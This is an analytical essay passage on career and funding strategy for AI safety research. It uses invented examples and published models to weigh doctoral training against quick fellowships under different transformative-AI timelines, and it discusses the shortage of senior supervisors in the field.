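Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to existential risks, which could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), he argued that training should come early because people then have longer to use it, and that the same goes for recruiting others and moving people onto better problems. He thought an hour of early recruitment could well produce a hundred hours of work later.

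Direct research may be less valuable when done early, because the distant future is hard to foresee. Someone who spends a decade on a danger that is still far off may find that it was the wrong danger, or that other researchers would have solved it anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later. He therefore wanted the next decade to go mostly to training, growth and choosing a direction, with more direct research in the decades after that.

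That advice depended on having plenty of time. Ord relied on a survey in which experts' median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. The decade he set aside for preparation is over, and his own median for transformative AI is now 2038. Researchers can also now experiment on systems that resemble the ones they worry about, so nearsightedness is a much weaker reason to put off research than it was in 2014.

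The arrival date still matters for what people learn. Ord noted that general-purpose resources hold their value better because people can apply them to whatever turns out to matter. Broad training in designing experiments is one such resource. A thesis on one technique may not hold its value if companies have dropped the technique by the time the student graduates.

Ord also argued that some research should start well before the end because of what he called serial depth. Some work has to go through many stages in order, like building the storeys of a skyscraper, so adding people at the end can't make up for a late start. He was less certain of this than of anything else in the essay, and the business examples he knew suggested a head start of only a couple of years. Serial depth favours starting on a long agenda soon, which doctoral students can also do if they are free to choose their topic.

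### When a PhD overtakes a fellowship

An invented example shows how the arrival date affects the choice. Two equally able people start at the same time. One takes the fast route and produces 1 unit of research a year from month six. The other starts a PhD and produces 0.5 units a year for five years, then 2 a year.

By graduation, the student has produced 2.5 units and the fast entrant has produced 4.5. The graduate then closes the gap by 1 unit a year, so the break-even date, when both have produced the same total, is two years after graduation and seven years after they started. If they start in autumn 2027, the fast route is better when transformative AI arrives before autumn 2034, and the PhD is better when it arrives later.

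The same calculation works for other figures. Suppose that a degree takes L years, that the fast entrant is D units ahead at the end of it, and that the graduate then produces p units a year against the fast entrant's f. The break-even date is

T = L + D ÷ (p − f)

In the example this is 5 + 2 ÷ (2 − 1), or seven years.

The example understates the fast entrant's output because it assumes that five years of research doesn't make them better at it. If their output rises to 1.5 units a year after year five, the graduate closes the gap by only half a unit a year, and the break-even point moves to nine years. At 1.75 units, it moves to 13 years. At 2 units, the graduate never catches up.

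The student's research output during the PhD also matters, but less. A student who does no useful research before graduating breaks even after 9.5 years instead of 7, and one who produces 0.8 units a year breaks even after 5.5.

The formula's result therefore depends mostly on the gap in research output between a PhD graduate and the same person after five years in a research job. Gleave and his commenters argued about this gap, but nobody has measured it. Someone who thinks it is large can justify a PhD on fairly short timelines, while someone who thinks it is small will struggle to justify one on almost any timeline, at least by research output.

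### Planning for several dates at once

Ben-Porath assumed that the worker knows the end date. A student has only probabilities, and the simplest way to use them is to work out what each route produces for each date, then average the results weighted by probability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that transformative AI arrives in three years with probability 0.3, in eight years with probability 0.4 and in 20 years with probability 0.3.

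| Arrival | Probability | Fast route | Fast route, improving after year five | PhD | PhD, leaving after two years if arrival is near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 8 years | 0.4 | 7.5 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 20 years | 0.3 | 19.5 | 27.0 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| Expected output | | 9.60 | 12.45 | 13.60 | 13.75 |

The PhD yields 13.6 units and the other route 9.6, even though there is a 30% chance that AI arrives before the student graduates. Almost all of the difference comes from the 20-year case, in which the graduate has 15 years to use the training. A student who planned only for the middle date would see a difference of 1 unit and miss the much larger one in the 20-year case.

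In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord recommends planning for the whole range in this way. He lists completing a PhD and training promising students among the projects that are worth less than quicker ones over three years but can be worth far more over longer periods. He gives the example of a book, which needs about five years to have its effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI by then at 1 in 5, so a new book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He once thought it might be too late to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, but now considers it one of the best things he has done.

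A PhD loses more than 20% on the same forecast. Its benefit is better work in each later year, and an arrival in year six or seven would cut off nearly all of those years, whereas a book has much of its effect soon after it comes out. Ord's general advice allows for a larger loss. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have its effect, it will remain their best option about half the time after they account for AI timelines, because people's best option is often several times better than their second best. If he is right, a student with one outstanding doctoral offer and a mediocre fellowship should usually take the PhD, but a student with two good offers should give more weight to when transformative AI might arrive.

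Kidd had proposed an exercise for individuals in *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* (2023). The "argmax" is the option with the highest score. Kidd had noticed newcomers adopting short timelines and dropping everything for research that might pay off quickly, though many lacked the experience to contribute much in time. He suggested that they write down:

- their probabilities for AGI in 2027, 2032 and 2042;
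- what they would do if they were certain of each date;
- how much each plan would reduce the chance of catastrophe.

They would then multiply each plan's effect by the probability of its date and work towards the plan with the highest result.

Taken literally, the exercise scores each plan only for the date it was designed for. With the invented figures, the PhD would get 9.75 points for the 20-year case and the fellowship 0.75 for the three-year case. That leaves out the 19.5 units the fellow would produce if AI took 20 years. Someone using the exercise should score every plan for every date, as in the table. Kidd partly addresses this by suggesting that people who dislike risk choose a plan that achieves something in all three cases. He wrote the post in 30 minutes, after thinking about the model for only a few hours.

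The commenters mostly worried that people would fill in the wrong numbers. Several thought newcomers underrate how much they could do before transformative AI if it arrives early. One pointed out that a few people had made useful contributions within their first year, although most of them had a background in machine learning. Another thought governance and outreach were neglected ways to help quickly. A commenter who expected AGI within five years asked why Kidd had not chosen 2024, 2026 and 2028. With hindsight, Kidd's dates were better for someone deciding in 2023. A student who rejected a PhD because of the commenter's dates could have finished more than half of it by now. But 2027 is about to begin, so anyone doing the exercise today needs new dates.

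Another objection is that the exercise undervalues plans that teach people about timelines or their own ability. Someone certain of a date would have no reason to choose a plan for what it taught them about either, but real students are uncertain about both. That uncertainty favours trying research for a few months before starting a PhD, which one commenter recommended to people who expect to be great researchers in ten years but have never done any research.

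Kidd also asked readers to consider what would happen if everyone followed his method. One commenter answered that if they all started PhDs, the field would produce less research in the meantime, and other machine learning researchers would have less to build on. A funder paying for 50 places can't ignore this effect, but a student reasonably can, because one person makes little difference to the total.

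### Whether early work counts for more

The table gives a unit of research the same value no matter when transformative AI arrives. Many people in AI safety think this is wrong because they expect each unit to do more good, or have more "leverage", if AI arrives soon.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the clearest argument, which is that if AI arrives early, fewer people will have had time to work on safety, so each person's contribution is a larger part of the total. Ord added a note to his 2014 essay accepting this as a reason to do some direct research sooner, as a hedge. Cotton-Barratt turned the argument into a formula in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). If a problem's difficulty is uncertain across several orders of magnitude, each doubling of the work adds roughly the same chance of solving it. One more unit of work therefore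 adds a chance proportional to 1/x, where x is the total work done before the deadline.

Cotton-Barratt used this to compare work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in the 50 years after that. By his colleagues' median estimates, early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, people could target work on the early problem 1.5 times as well, and the late problem would receive ten times as many resources in total. Multiplying the three figures gives 3.3, so extra work on the early problem was about three times as valuable as extra work on the late one.

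Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite assumption, that today's work mainly attracts more people and money, which grow exponentially until AI arrives. Under this assumption, extra work on the late problem was about 1.5 times as valuable as extra work on the early one. He expected the truth to lie between the two results and took them as weak support for giving more attention to early arrival.

The estimates behind these results varied widely. Multiplying the lowest three makes early work worth about an eighth as much as late work, and multiplying the highest three makes it worth about 150 times as much. Cotton-Barratt's early period also runs to 2035, which covers most of the dates that people now disagree about. The 1/x rule is therefore more useful than his results for making the choice today.

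Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) challenges the idea that early work generally counts for more. It compares cases in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. A later date leaves more time to recruit researchers, raise money and understand the problem. But it also gives governments and other organisations more time to deal with the risk themselves, so an individual's work may be less necessary.

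The note also considers what the future would be like if people prevented an AI takeover. A sudden arrival in 2027 might let a handful of people seize power with AI's help, and a late one might leave authoritarian governments with more influence. The future would be 30 to 50% more valuable if the automation came in 2035 rather than 2027, according to two sets of rough estimates. On those figures, someone who could cut the risk of a takeover by one percentage point before a 2035 arrival should focus on 2027 only if they could cut the risk by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points or so before an arrival that year.

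Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably meet that condition. It recommends that funders focus on dates nearer 2035, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully if there were little time to start projects and train people. It tentatively suggests that people who work on improving the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, plan for even later dates. Forethought concedes that redoing its estimates on a different day could easily reverse the ranking.

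The argument for concentrating on early arrival is strongest for people who already know the field well, and they have the least to gain from more training. A student choosing between a fellowship and a PhD can't yet do the work that gives an experienced researcher so much influence in 2027. A fellowship partly makes up for this because the student can rely on a mentor's judgement, so the case for choosing the fellowship is stronger for a student with a very good mentor than for one who would have to work alone.

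In a comment on *Broad Timelines*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that most people should still focus on short timelines. He put the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He thinks early arrival is more dangerous, more neglected, and easier to plan for because less of the world will have changed. He also expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI takes longer, and thinks work aimed at long timelines tends to be less useful if AI arrives early.

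That last claim would be a strong argument for fellowships if it applied to training. The invented example doesn't show whether it does. If AI takes 20 years, the fellow produces 60% as much as the graduate. If it takes three, the student produces 60% as much as the fellow. The two mistakes are equally bad in proportion, but choosing the fellowship when AI is 20 years away loses 13 units, while choosing the PhD when it is three years away loses 1. Greenblatt's argument therefore depends on how much more a unit is worth when time is short.

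Ord agrees that neglect makes direct work more valuable now, and thinks this sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late. He told Wiblin that he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. But he suspects that people already working on AI risk have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early arrival. If so, the field may be neglecting slower projects such as PhDs, and the next person to start one would add more than the average. Ord says he isn't sure, because nobody has a good view of everything the field is working on. Both he and Greenblatt make claims about the balance of the whole field, and counting how many people are training for each horizon would help settle them.

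Funders face a related question about how quickly to spend. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this question and tentatively concludes that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital each year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. In the version published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, the best schedule for a problem of medium difficulty did at least 39% better than a low constant rate of spending with a median AGI date of 2030, but only 12% better with a median of 2050. The model handles research by outsiders poorly, which matters most when AI is far away. It also doesn't address whether the money should go to fellowships or doctorates.

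### How much more early work would have to count

In the invented example, suppose the field has grown so much by the 20-year date that a unit of research then counts only a quarter as much as in the eight-year case. This removes most of the PhD's advantage, but the fast route is still better only if a unit counts more than about 4.6 times as much in the three-year case as in the eight-year case.

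The threshold is higher if students can leave the PhD early. If a student realises after two years that AI is about to arrive and moves straight into a research job, they produce 1 unit during the PhD and another in the third year, or 2.0 units instead of 1.5. Early work would then have to count about 9.2 times as much for the fast route to win. This assumes that the student gets a clear warning and that an employer hires them immediately, so 9.2 is the most favourable figure for the PhD.

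If the fast entrant improves to 1.5 units a year after year five, and the 20-year case stays at a quarter, the fast route wins narrowly even when early work gets no extra weight. A modest change in the assumption about how people learn on the job therefore affects the result more than a fourfold change in leverage.

Cotton-Barratt's 1/x rule gives one way to choose the weights instead of guessing them. Suppose the total amount of safety research grows by the same percentage every year. If it grows by 10%, then compared with the eight-year case, a unit of research counts 1.6 times as much in the three-year case and about a third as much in the 20-year case. If it grows by 25%, the figures are about three times and one-fifteenth.

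Under the original figures, in which the fast entrant doesn't improve, the fast route is better if growth is above about 21% a year, and the PhD is better if growth is lower. If the fast entrant does improve, the threshold drops to about 8%. Forethought gives 10 to 25% as the historical growth rate of the effective altruism community, where many AI safety researchers and funders come from. That range is entirely above the lower threshold and partly above the higher one.

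This is a reasonable argument for the fast route, but it assumes that the field's growth doesn't depend on the researchers being trained. If most of the growth comes from senior researchers training juniors, the calculation leaves out part of what people contribute by becoming senior researchers. The inputs are also too rough for the 21% threshold to be reliable.

Nobody knows how much research a PhD student does compared with a fellow, how much better a graduate's work is than that of someone with five years in a job, or how quickly the field will grow. The probabilities are also uncertain. Someone with Greenblatt's forecast should give the three-year case a probability well above 0.3, while someone with Ord's should give it less. A student can't resolve any of this before an application deadline, but can find out which assumption their choice depends on. Someone who prefers the PhD only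 when they assume they would learn nothing in a job should seriously consider the job.

Cotton-Barratt, whose figures were similarly uncertain, found that neither kind of work was several orders of magnitude better than the other, and concluded that an unusually good opportunity in one was often better than a typical opportunity in the other. For training, this supports Lawsen's advice to look at the particular position. An excellent supervisor could easily matter more than the difference between two forecasts, unless the forecasts are as far apart as 2027 and 2038.

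### What a slowdown would change

The arrival date also depends on whether AI companies slow down. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies, including his own, must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if people used it to advance alignment (*Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, The Indian Express).

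In the invented example, an extra year or two before AI arrives favours long training only if AI would otherwise have arrived after the student graduated or shortly before. If a slowdown turns a three-year wait into a five-year one, AI arrives just as the student graduates. The student has spent the extra time finishing the degree and produces 2.5 units in total, while the fast entrant produces 4.5. The fast entrant's lead therefore doubles from 1 unit to 2.

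If only the three-year case moves in this way, early work has to count only 2.3 times as much as work in the eight-year case for the fast route to be the better choice, down from 4.6 times. A student who can leave after two years would do better, producing 4 units before the five-year date and keeping the fast entrant's lead at half a unit.

A two-year slowdown changes which route is better if it delays transformative AI from six years away to eight, because the fast route is one unit ahead at six years and the PhD is one unit ahead at eight. A one-year delay would make them equal. If AI would have taken eight years anyway, the PhD is already the better choice, and two more years increase its lead from one unit to three. Someone whose forecast is centred a year or two before their own break-even date therefore has good reason to follow negotiations over a slowdown. Someone who expects AI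 in 2028 would choose the fast route with or without a two-year delay.

Research done in the extra year or two might also do more good than the same amount of work now, if companies gave researchers the time and access to study systems close to the dangerous ones. Amodei calls current models an almost endless source of insight into how to build AI well. People who had already finished their training would benefit most from the extra time, whichever route they had taken. Among people who start in 2027, those who had finished would be mainly the fellows.

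A student can't count on getting this time. Amodei's plan depends on companies agreeing on limits, some of which could raise legal problems without government support, and then on agreement with rival countries. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added principles for legislation and a list of voluntary steps by Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also delayed some training. A delay at one company does little to postpone transformative AI if another company gets there first. For now, a slowdown is a reason to put somewhat more probability on the years just after 2030, and people who start a PhD in 2027 will still be students for the first two of those years.

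## How switching too early or too late changes the supply of senior researchers

A student who works out a personal break-even date counts only their own research, but senior researchers also make other people's research possible by choosing questions for juniors and catching their mistakes. A funder who moves money from doctorates to fellowships therefore changes what the whole field can do several years later. The harm from a badly timed switch would depend on how scarce senior researchers already are and how quickly the field could replace those it failed to train.

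### The shortage of supervisors

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS about their hiring needs. Their organisations included AI companies, non-profits, think tanks and government bodies. He found that many talented juniors were trying to enter the field, but that technical organisations had too few senior people to supervise them. Money alone doesn't solve this, because an organisation that grows too quickly can overwhelm its senior staff.

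Employers therefore avoid hiring anyone who needs much supervision. They want people who can set an agenda and contribute straight away, which usually means senior researchers. A bad hire would waste supervision they can't spare, so they rely above all on references from researchers they trust, and they give little weight to praise from a professor they don't know. A junior without a trusted reference can easily get stuck, because people become senior by doing supervised work and few employers offer it.

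The interviews are good evidence that employers feel short of supervisors, but they don't measure the shortage. MATS picked the organisations, and Teichman reports his impressions instead of counting answers. He did fewer interviews about governance, where employers mainly wanted people who knew policy and had worked in government. MATS also runs training programmes and asked for donations at the end of the report. Some large organisations could have absorbed more people, but internal limits on headcount, rather than a lack of supervisors, stopped them from hiring.

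*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of publications on hiring in the field, reaches much the same conclusion, that young researchers are plentiful and seniors who could mentor them are scarce. Research managers, who help researchers plan and finish their work, are particularly hard to find, although a good one doesn't have to be a great researcher. The review's author had been in AI safety for only four months and warns that much of the material comes from MATS and Kidd, so the review's agreement with the interviews is weaker evidence than it looks.

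A shortage of managers can also reduce the number of senior researchers. The review's author suspects that when an organisation can't find a leader, one of its researchers sometimes takes the job out of duty. The field then has one fewer person supervising research, even though the organisation appears to have solved its problem.

Training programmes are growing much faster than the supply of supervisors. In spring 2026, Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run such programmes, expected more than 20 research fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that year. They counted about seven fellowships, with around 300 fellows in total, for other roles such as managers, grantmakers and communications staff. They estimated that the field employs a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles, so a single year's research fellows could equal a large fraction of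 the researchers already working.

The number of fellows overstates the number of new researchers, since some fellows take part in two programmes and others leave the field. Kairos and Constellation also published these numbers to announce their own programme for people who don't do research, so they had a reason to stress the imbalance. But even if only a quarter of the fellows found research jobs, employers would have to supervise at least 500 extra juniors every year.

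Fellowships can grow this fast because they need little of a mentor's time. At the MATS minimum of an hour a week for 12 weeks, 2,500 fellows would need 30,000 hours of mentoring, about what 17 people could provide working full time for a year. The real figure is higher because mentors also choose fellows and read drafts. A junior employee may need that hour every week for several years. The number of fellows can therefore rise quickly while the number of people who become senior barely changes.

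### A three-year break in doctoral training

An invented field shows what happens when funders switch too early. It starts with 100 senior researchers, and 5% of them leave each year. Twenty people start a doctorate each year, and all of them become senior five years later. Students who were already partway through when the example begins keep the supply going for the first five years. The number of seniors at the end of each year is

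seniors = 0.95 × last year's seniors + people who started five years earlier

Suppose funders stop paying for new doctorates in years 1 to 3, send those 60 people to fellowships instead, and resume in year 4. Suppose also, as a worst case, that none of the 60 ever becomes senior.

| End of year | Seniors if doctorates continue | Seniors after a break in years 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
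| 3 | 143 | 143 |
| 5 | 168 | 168 |
| 6 | 179 | 159 |
| 7 | 190 | 151 |
| 8 | 201 | 144 |
| 10 | 220 | 169 |
| 13 | 246 | 202 |

The switch seems harmless for five years. A funder who reviewed it in year 5 would find as many seniors as before, plus 60 people who had started work early, and might well call it a success. The number of seniors then falls for three years. By year 8 the field has 57 (28%) fewer than it would have had, and the students who started in year 4 can't help until year 9. The field doesn't pass 201 seniors until year 13, five years late. The delay is two years longer than the three-year break because seniors kept leaving in years 6 to 8 and nobody replaced them.

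If year 1 is 2027, the gap opens in 2032 and is widest in 2034. It would do no damage if transformative AI arrived in 2030, but would be serious if it arrived around 2038, Ord's median.

The worst case probably understates how many senior researchers fellowships produce. If half of the 60 fellows become senior as quickly as doctoral students do, the field has 172 senior researchers in year 8, and the loss falls to 29. If all 60 do, there is no loss. The loss is also smaller if many doctoral students would never have become senior.

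### Switching too late

The critical period is the time when safety research matters most, probably just before transformative AI arrives. If this period comes in year 3, the field will have 143 senior researchers whether or not funders switched in year 1, because everyone who is senior by then started training before the example began.

Funders who kept paying for doctorates lose some junior research. By the end of year 3, 60 people have started doctorates and none has finished. In the earlier two-person example, a fellow produced 1 unit of research a year from month six, and a doctoral student produced half a unit a year from the start. At those rates, these people would have produced 90 units by the end of year 3 as fellows, but produce only 60 units as students. Switching too late therefore loses 30 units of research, a third of what they could have produced.

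Switching too late reduces the number of senior researchers only if people can become senior on the job in the time left. For example, if a quarter of the fellows who started in year 1 could supervise others within two years, the fast route would add five seniors by year 3, bringing the field's total to 148 instead of 143. Some people do rise that quickly. But if Gleave is right that leading research typically takes around five years of practice, almost nobody who starts in year 1 will be ready to lead by year 3, whichever route they choose.

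This makes a late switch somewhat less damaging than it first appears. Employers already have more juniors than they can supervise, so another 60 might struggle to find jobs where they could produce a full unit a year. Doctoral students often learn from professors who wouldn't otherwise supervise anyone at a safety organisation, so the slow route can draw on more mentors. But people who think transformative AI would be unusually dangerous if it arrived early will value the 30 lost units much more than 30 units in year 8.

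Funders could also halve the number of doctoral places in years 1 to 3 instead of closing them. The field would then gain 15 units of junior research by year 3 and be short of at most 29 seniors in year 8. In this example, the gain and the shortage are both proportional to the size of the cut, so the arithmetic alone is no reason to prefer a compromise. A practical reason is that a professor who can't fund any safety students for three years may move the whole group to another topic, and funders might not be able to win it back in year 4.

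### Fewer seniors train fewer juniors

The example so far assumes that 20 people start training each year, regardless of how many senior researchers there are. If mentor capacity limits the field, a shortage of senior researchers also reduces how many people can start.

Suppose the field takes in one new trainee each year for every five seniors it had at the end of the previous year. It starts with the same 20 trainees, but the number now rises as the field grows. In year 8, the field has 210 seniors if there is no break and 144, as before, if it takes no new trainees in years 1 to 3. The gap of 66 narrows to 56 by year 11, then starts to widen, reaching 73 in year 14, because the smaller group of seniors took on fewer trainees in years 7 to 9. The field doesn't catch up without supervisors from elsewhere or a deliberate effort to train more people per supervisor.

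An early switch can therefore have a lasting effect where a shortage of supervisors limits the intake, as the MATS interviews suggest it does in much of technical AI safety. Where money limits the intake, the version with 20 trainees a year is a better guide, and the gap closes gradually.

Both versions assume that everyone who finishes training gets to lead research, which often isn't true in American mathematics. *A Discrete-Time Model of the Academic Pipeline in Mathematical Sciences* (2026) simulates departments that can hire permanent staff only when others leave. In the simulations, postdoctoral researchers accumulate in temporary posts even if universities award the same number of doctorates or fewer. The simulations show how this backlog forms but don't estimate its size from data.

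A three-year break would do less harm in a field with a queue like that, because employers could promote people who were already waiting. AI safety as a whole probably doesn't have such a queue, since its organisations are growing and looking for people to lead teams. There may be small queues among researchers who want to become professors and at large organisations that limit headcount. Training more people for those jobs would lengthen the queues without adding supervisors.

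### What happened to engineers

Freeman (1976) argued in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* that the delay between starting and finishing training makes the number of new engineers swing between too few and too many. An appendix to the National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) explains that when demand for engineers jumps, as it did when the United States set up NASA in 1958, employers must wait about four years for new graduates. In the meantime, they compete for existing engineers, salaries rise, and people talk of a shortage.

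The high salaries attract students, who choose engineering as if salaries won't change. Four years later they all graduate at about the same time, and employers will hire that many only at lower pay. People start to talk of a glut instead of a shortage, fewer students choose engineering, and after another four years the number of engineers falls. In the Academy's example, the swings get smaller each time until the market settles. This is called the cobweb model because a graph of the process looks like a cobweb.

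Funders could cause a similar swing in the invented field. Suppose they notice the fall in seniors in year 6 and double the number of doctoral places to 40 for three years. Those students become senior in years 11 to 13. If the intake stays at the original 20 in other years, the field has 57 fewer seniors in year 8 than it would have had without the break, and 13 more in year 13. In AI safety, a surplus of seniors would do much less harm than a shortage, since the extra people could supervise juniors who now have no supervisor, but the funders would still have paid for them at the wrong time.

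In a 1988 thesis, Syverson reran Freeman's model for 1948 to 1972, extended it to 1986 and found that it closely followed the number of students starting engineering degrees. Starting salaries and spending on research and development were among the most important influences on that number.

The main objection is that students aren't so short-sighted. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, agreed that enrolment responds strongly to career prospects, but found that a model in which students partly forecast future demand fits the data reasonably well. Students who look ahead will realise that many others are enrolling for the same reason and that salaries may fall before they graduate. Some will choose another subject, so enrolment swings less. In an account of this work, the National Academies also conclude that the supply of engineers should be less volatile than the cobweb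 model implies.

A good fit to past data can't fully settle the argument. *Cobweb versus rational expectations models* finds that, for teachers, a cobweb model fits almost as well as one in which people make the best forecasts they can, yet simulations of the two models give very different results. *Cyclical Occupational Choice in a Model with Rational Wage Expectations* describes a market in which the number of new workers can rise and fall in cycles even though people forecast wages well and can change occupation freely. The reasonable lesson from engineering is that training delays can produce shortages and gluts, but that these are usually milder than Freeman's model suggests because people look ahead.

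Ryoo and Rosen's model has nearly the same parts as the invented field. QuantEcon's *Rosen Schooling Model* describes it using the number of engineers, the number of students who start each year, a fixed period of schooling, and the wage, which the invented field leaves out. Students learn from the wage that a shortage has begun, and forward-looking students use it to guess what will happen next.

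AI safety has no equally clear signal. Applicants and funders respond partly to pay and partly to forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, and those forecasts can change a lot within a year. If many people read the same forecast and abandon doctorates in 2027, a shortage of senior researchers in 2034 won't show up in salaries until it is nearly too late to train more. A forward-looking student might start a doctorate because others have stopped, since having fewer graduates would make a researcher who finishes in 2032 more valuable. This makes sense only if the student thinks there is a good chance that transformative AI will still be some years away in 2032.

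The field also depends on a few funders. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says Coefficient Giving probably provides well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. In engineering, thousands of students have different expectations, so their mistakes partly cancel out. In AI safety, if one large funder changed its mind about doctorates, it could shift most of the field's philanthropically funded places at once, although universities and governments would still pay for others.

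An engineer can be useful soon after a four-year degree, while an AI safety researcher may need five years for a doctorate and several more before leading a group. According to the National Academies, economists discussing Ryoo and Rosen's work warned that it would be harder to apply to people with PhDs, because the delays are much longer and employers can replace them with people who have other degrees. Longer delays make it harder for even a careful student to predict what the field will need.

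Organisers can set up an AI safety fellowship within months, but training a senior researcher takes longer. A sudden rise in interest and funding should therefore produce plenty of junior researchers and a shortage of senior ones, which is what Teichman's interviewees described.

After the United States expanded temporary visas for skilled workers in 1990, engineering employers could shorten the delay to about a year by hiring from abroad. The National Academy of Engineering thinks this made the cycles shorter and the salary changes smaller. AI safety organisations could try to shorten their own delay by recruiting people who are already senior in other fields.

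### Recruiting people who are already senior

An established scientist who moves into AI safety has already spent years learning to lead research. In the invented field, such moves could add far more seniors by year 3 than waiting for the quickest juniors to advance. They matter even more to people who expect the critical period sooner. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *It's still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez urges people who have been building skills and standing elsewhere to switch now, because she thinks AI companies could reach a point of no return within 12 to 18 months. A new fellow could do some useful research in that time but would almost certainly not become senior.

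Experienced professionals have fewer ways into AI safety than students do. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* names several organisations that advise them, including Successif and High Impact Professionals, but the author knows of none that reaches large numbers of professionals, gives them relevant experience and places them with employers. University AI safety groups do much of this for students. Kairos, which supports those groups across many universities, had only three employees until shortly before the review appeared. The author doubts that anyone can build something quite as effective for professionals, who are harder to reach, but thinks people have hardly tried.

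Some new programmes are trying to ease the shortage of senior people. M3, the paid fellowship for senior security professionals, came out of the Generator Residency, according to cleverhack. Kairos and Constellation announced the residency, a three-month programme for people outside research, in spring 2026, and it ran from June to August. M3 was on cleverhack's list by early November. People who are good at starting programmes can therefore help with the shortage even if they never do research themselves. Nobody can yet tell how many security professionals M3 will bring into the field.

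Anthropic (2026) is recruiting more broadly through the Anthropic Residency, a placement of six weeks, three months or six months for people who have led ambitious technical work. Anthropic invites professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technology companies and senior engineers (staff level), and doesn't require any background in machine learning. Residents work on problems outlined by Anthropic's researchers, with a mentor, a computing budget and time to study. The pay is equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year, or about $81,000 to $115,000 for 12 weeks, several times a MATS fellow's stipend for the same period. That could be good value if a resident is soon supervising several juniors, but not if the resident needs years of further training.

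Anthropic reasons that AI research increasingly depends on the ability to frame an agenda and judge what is worth doing, and that senior people in quantitative fields often already have this ability. Many of its own senior researchers began as physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists or software engineers. Their careers show that people can make the move, but not how long it takes or how often people succeed, because those who tried and went back to physics, for example, aren't among Anthropic's researchers.

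A physics professor who becomes a resident will probably know how to plan experiments, supervise students and drop an idea that isn't working, but will know much less about which results would make AI safer. Gleave considers this the biggest gap even in the training of machine learning students. A few months with a good mentor may not be enough to fill it. Until it is filled, the professor could help a junior researcher carry out a project but might approve the wrong one.

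The residency also takes up mentors' time before it produces any new mentors. Each resident meets regularly with an Anthropic researcher, who could have spent that time on a fellow. This is a good exchange if the resident goes on to supervise others within a year or so, but a poor one if the resident leaves after six weeks or stays to do research alone. Anthropic wants residents to be able to continue in full-time AI research, there or elsewhere, and some of that research may have little to do with safety. Applications for this round closed on 22 November, so there are no results yet.

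The MATS Residency is slower. Its Bridge track is for experienced academics and industry researchers who have a record in a nearby field and need time to build one in AI safety (MATS, 2026). A machine learning professor could use it for a sabbatical. The Anchor track offers two years as a staff researcher to people who want to develop their own agenda without doing a PhD or a postdoc, and a third track is for founders of new agendas or organisations. Residents earn $155,000 to $285,000 and have no preset compute limit, according to MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*. The winter intake starts in early 2027.

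Suppose half of the residency's 30 places a year went to seniors from other fields, and these 15 people started supervising AI safety research each year from year 2. The invented field would then have about 172 seniors in year 3 instead of 143. No change in how funders divide places between fellowships and doctorates would add nearly as many by then. If the residency continued, it would also replace three-quarters of the 20 people a year who would otherwise be missing in years 6 to 8. But this assumes that all 15 succeed each year and that none of them would have moved into AI safety anyway. A funder who stops paying for doctorates because they expect residencies to make up the difference is relying on programmes with no track record.

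### Hiring consultants

Funders could also pay consulting firms to do AI safety research. *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by Coefficient Giving, screened 2,121 organisations for firms that could do this work. It found 403 that offered machine learning consulting, with about 3.3 million employees between them. The study used keyword filters and language models to assess employees' LinkedIn profiles, and estimated that about 1,121 people were capable of technical machine learning research, with an 80% interval of 252 to 3,165.

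Even that wide range may not cover all the uncertainty. In a set of profiles labelled by human reviewers, the method identified 79% of the qualified people but also accepted about 7% of the unqualified ones. Without a statistical correction, that error rate would produce far more false matches than real ones among millions of employees, nearly all of them unqualified, so the total depends heavily on how well the correction works. The method also found only nine machine learning researchers among Anthropic's 2,000 employees, clearly far too few. Schons and colleagues attribute the undercount to using assumptions meant for consultancies and to having no individual assessments of Anthropic's staff.

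The researchers also tested firms with a three-day work trial in July and August 2025. They approached 97 firms, more than half of which weren't on the list of 403. Twenty applied and eight completed the trial. The task was to write code that removes selected knowledge from a model in several stages, and to fit it into an existing set of tests. The researchers recommended three firms for technical AI safety work, all of which had scored above 90%, recommended two more conditionally, and turned down the other three. AI agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 30 to 40% on the same task, though much stronger models have come out since.

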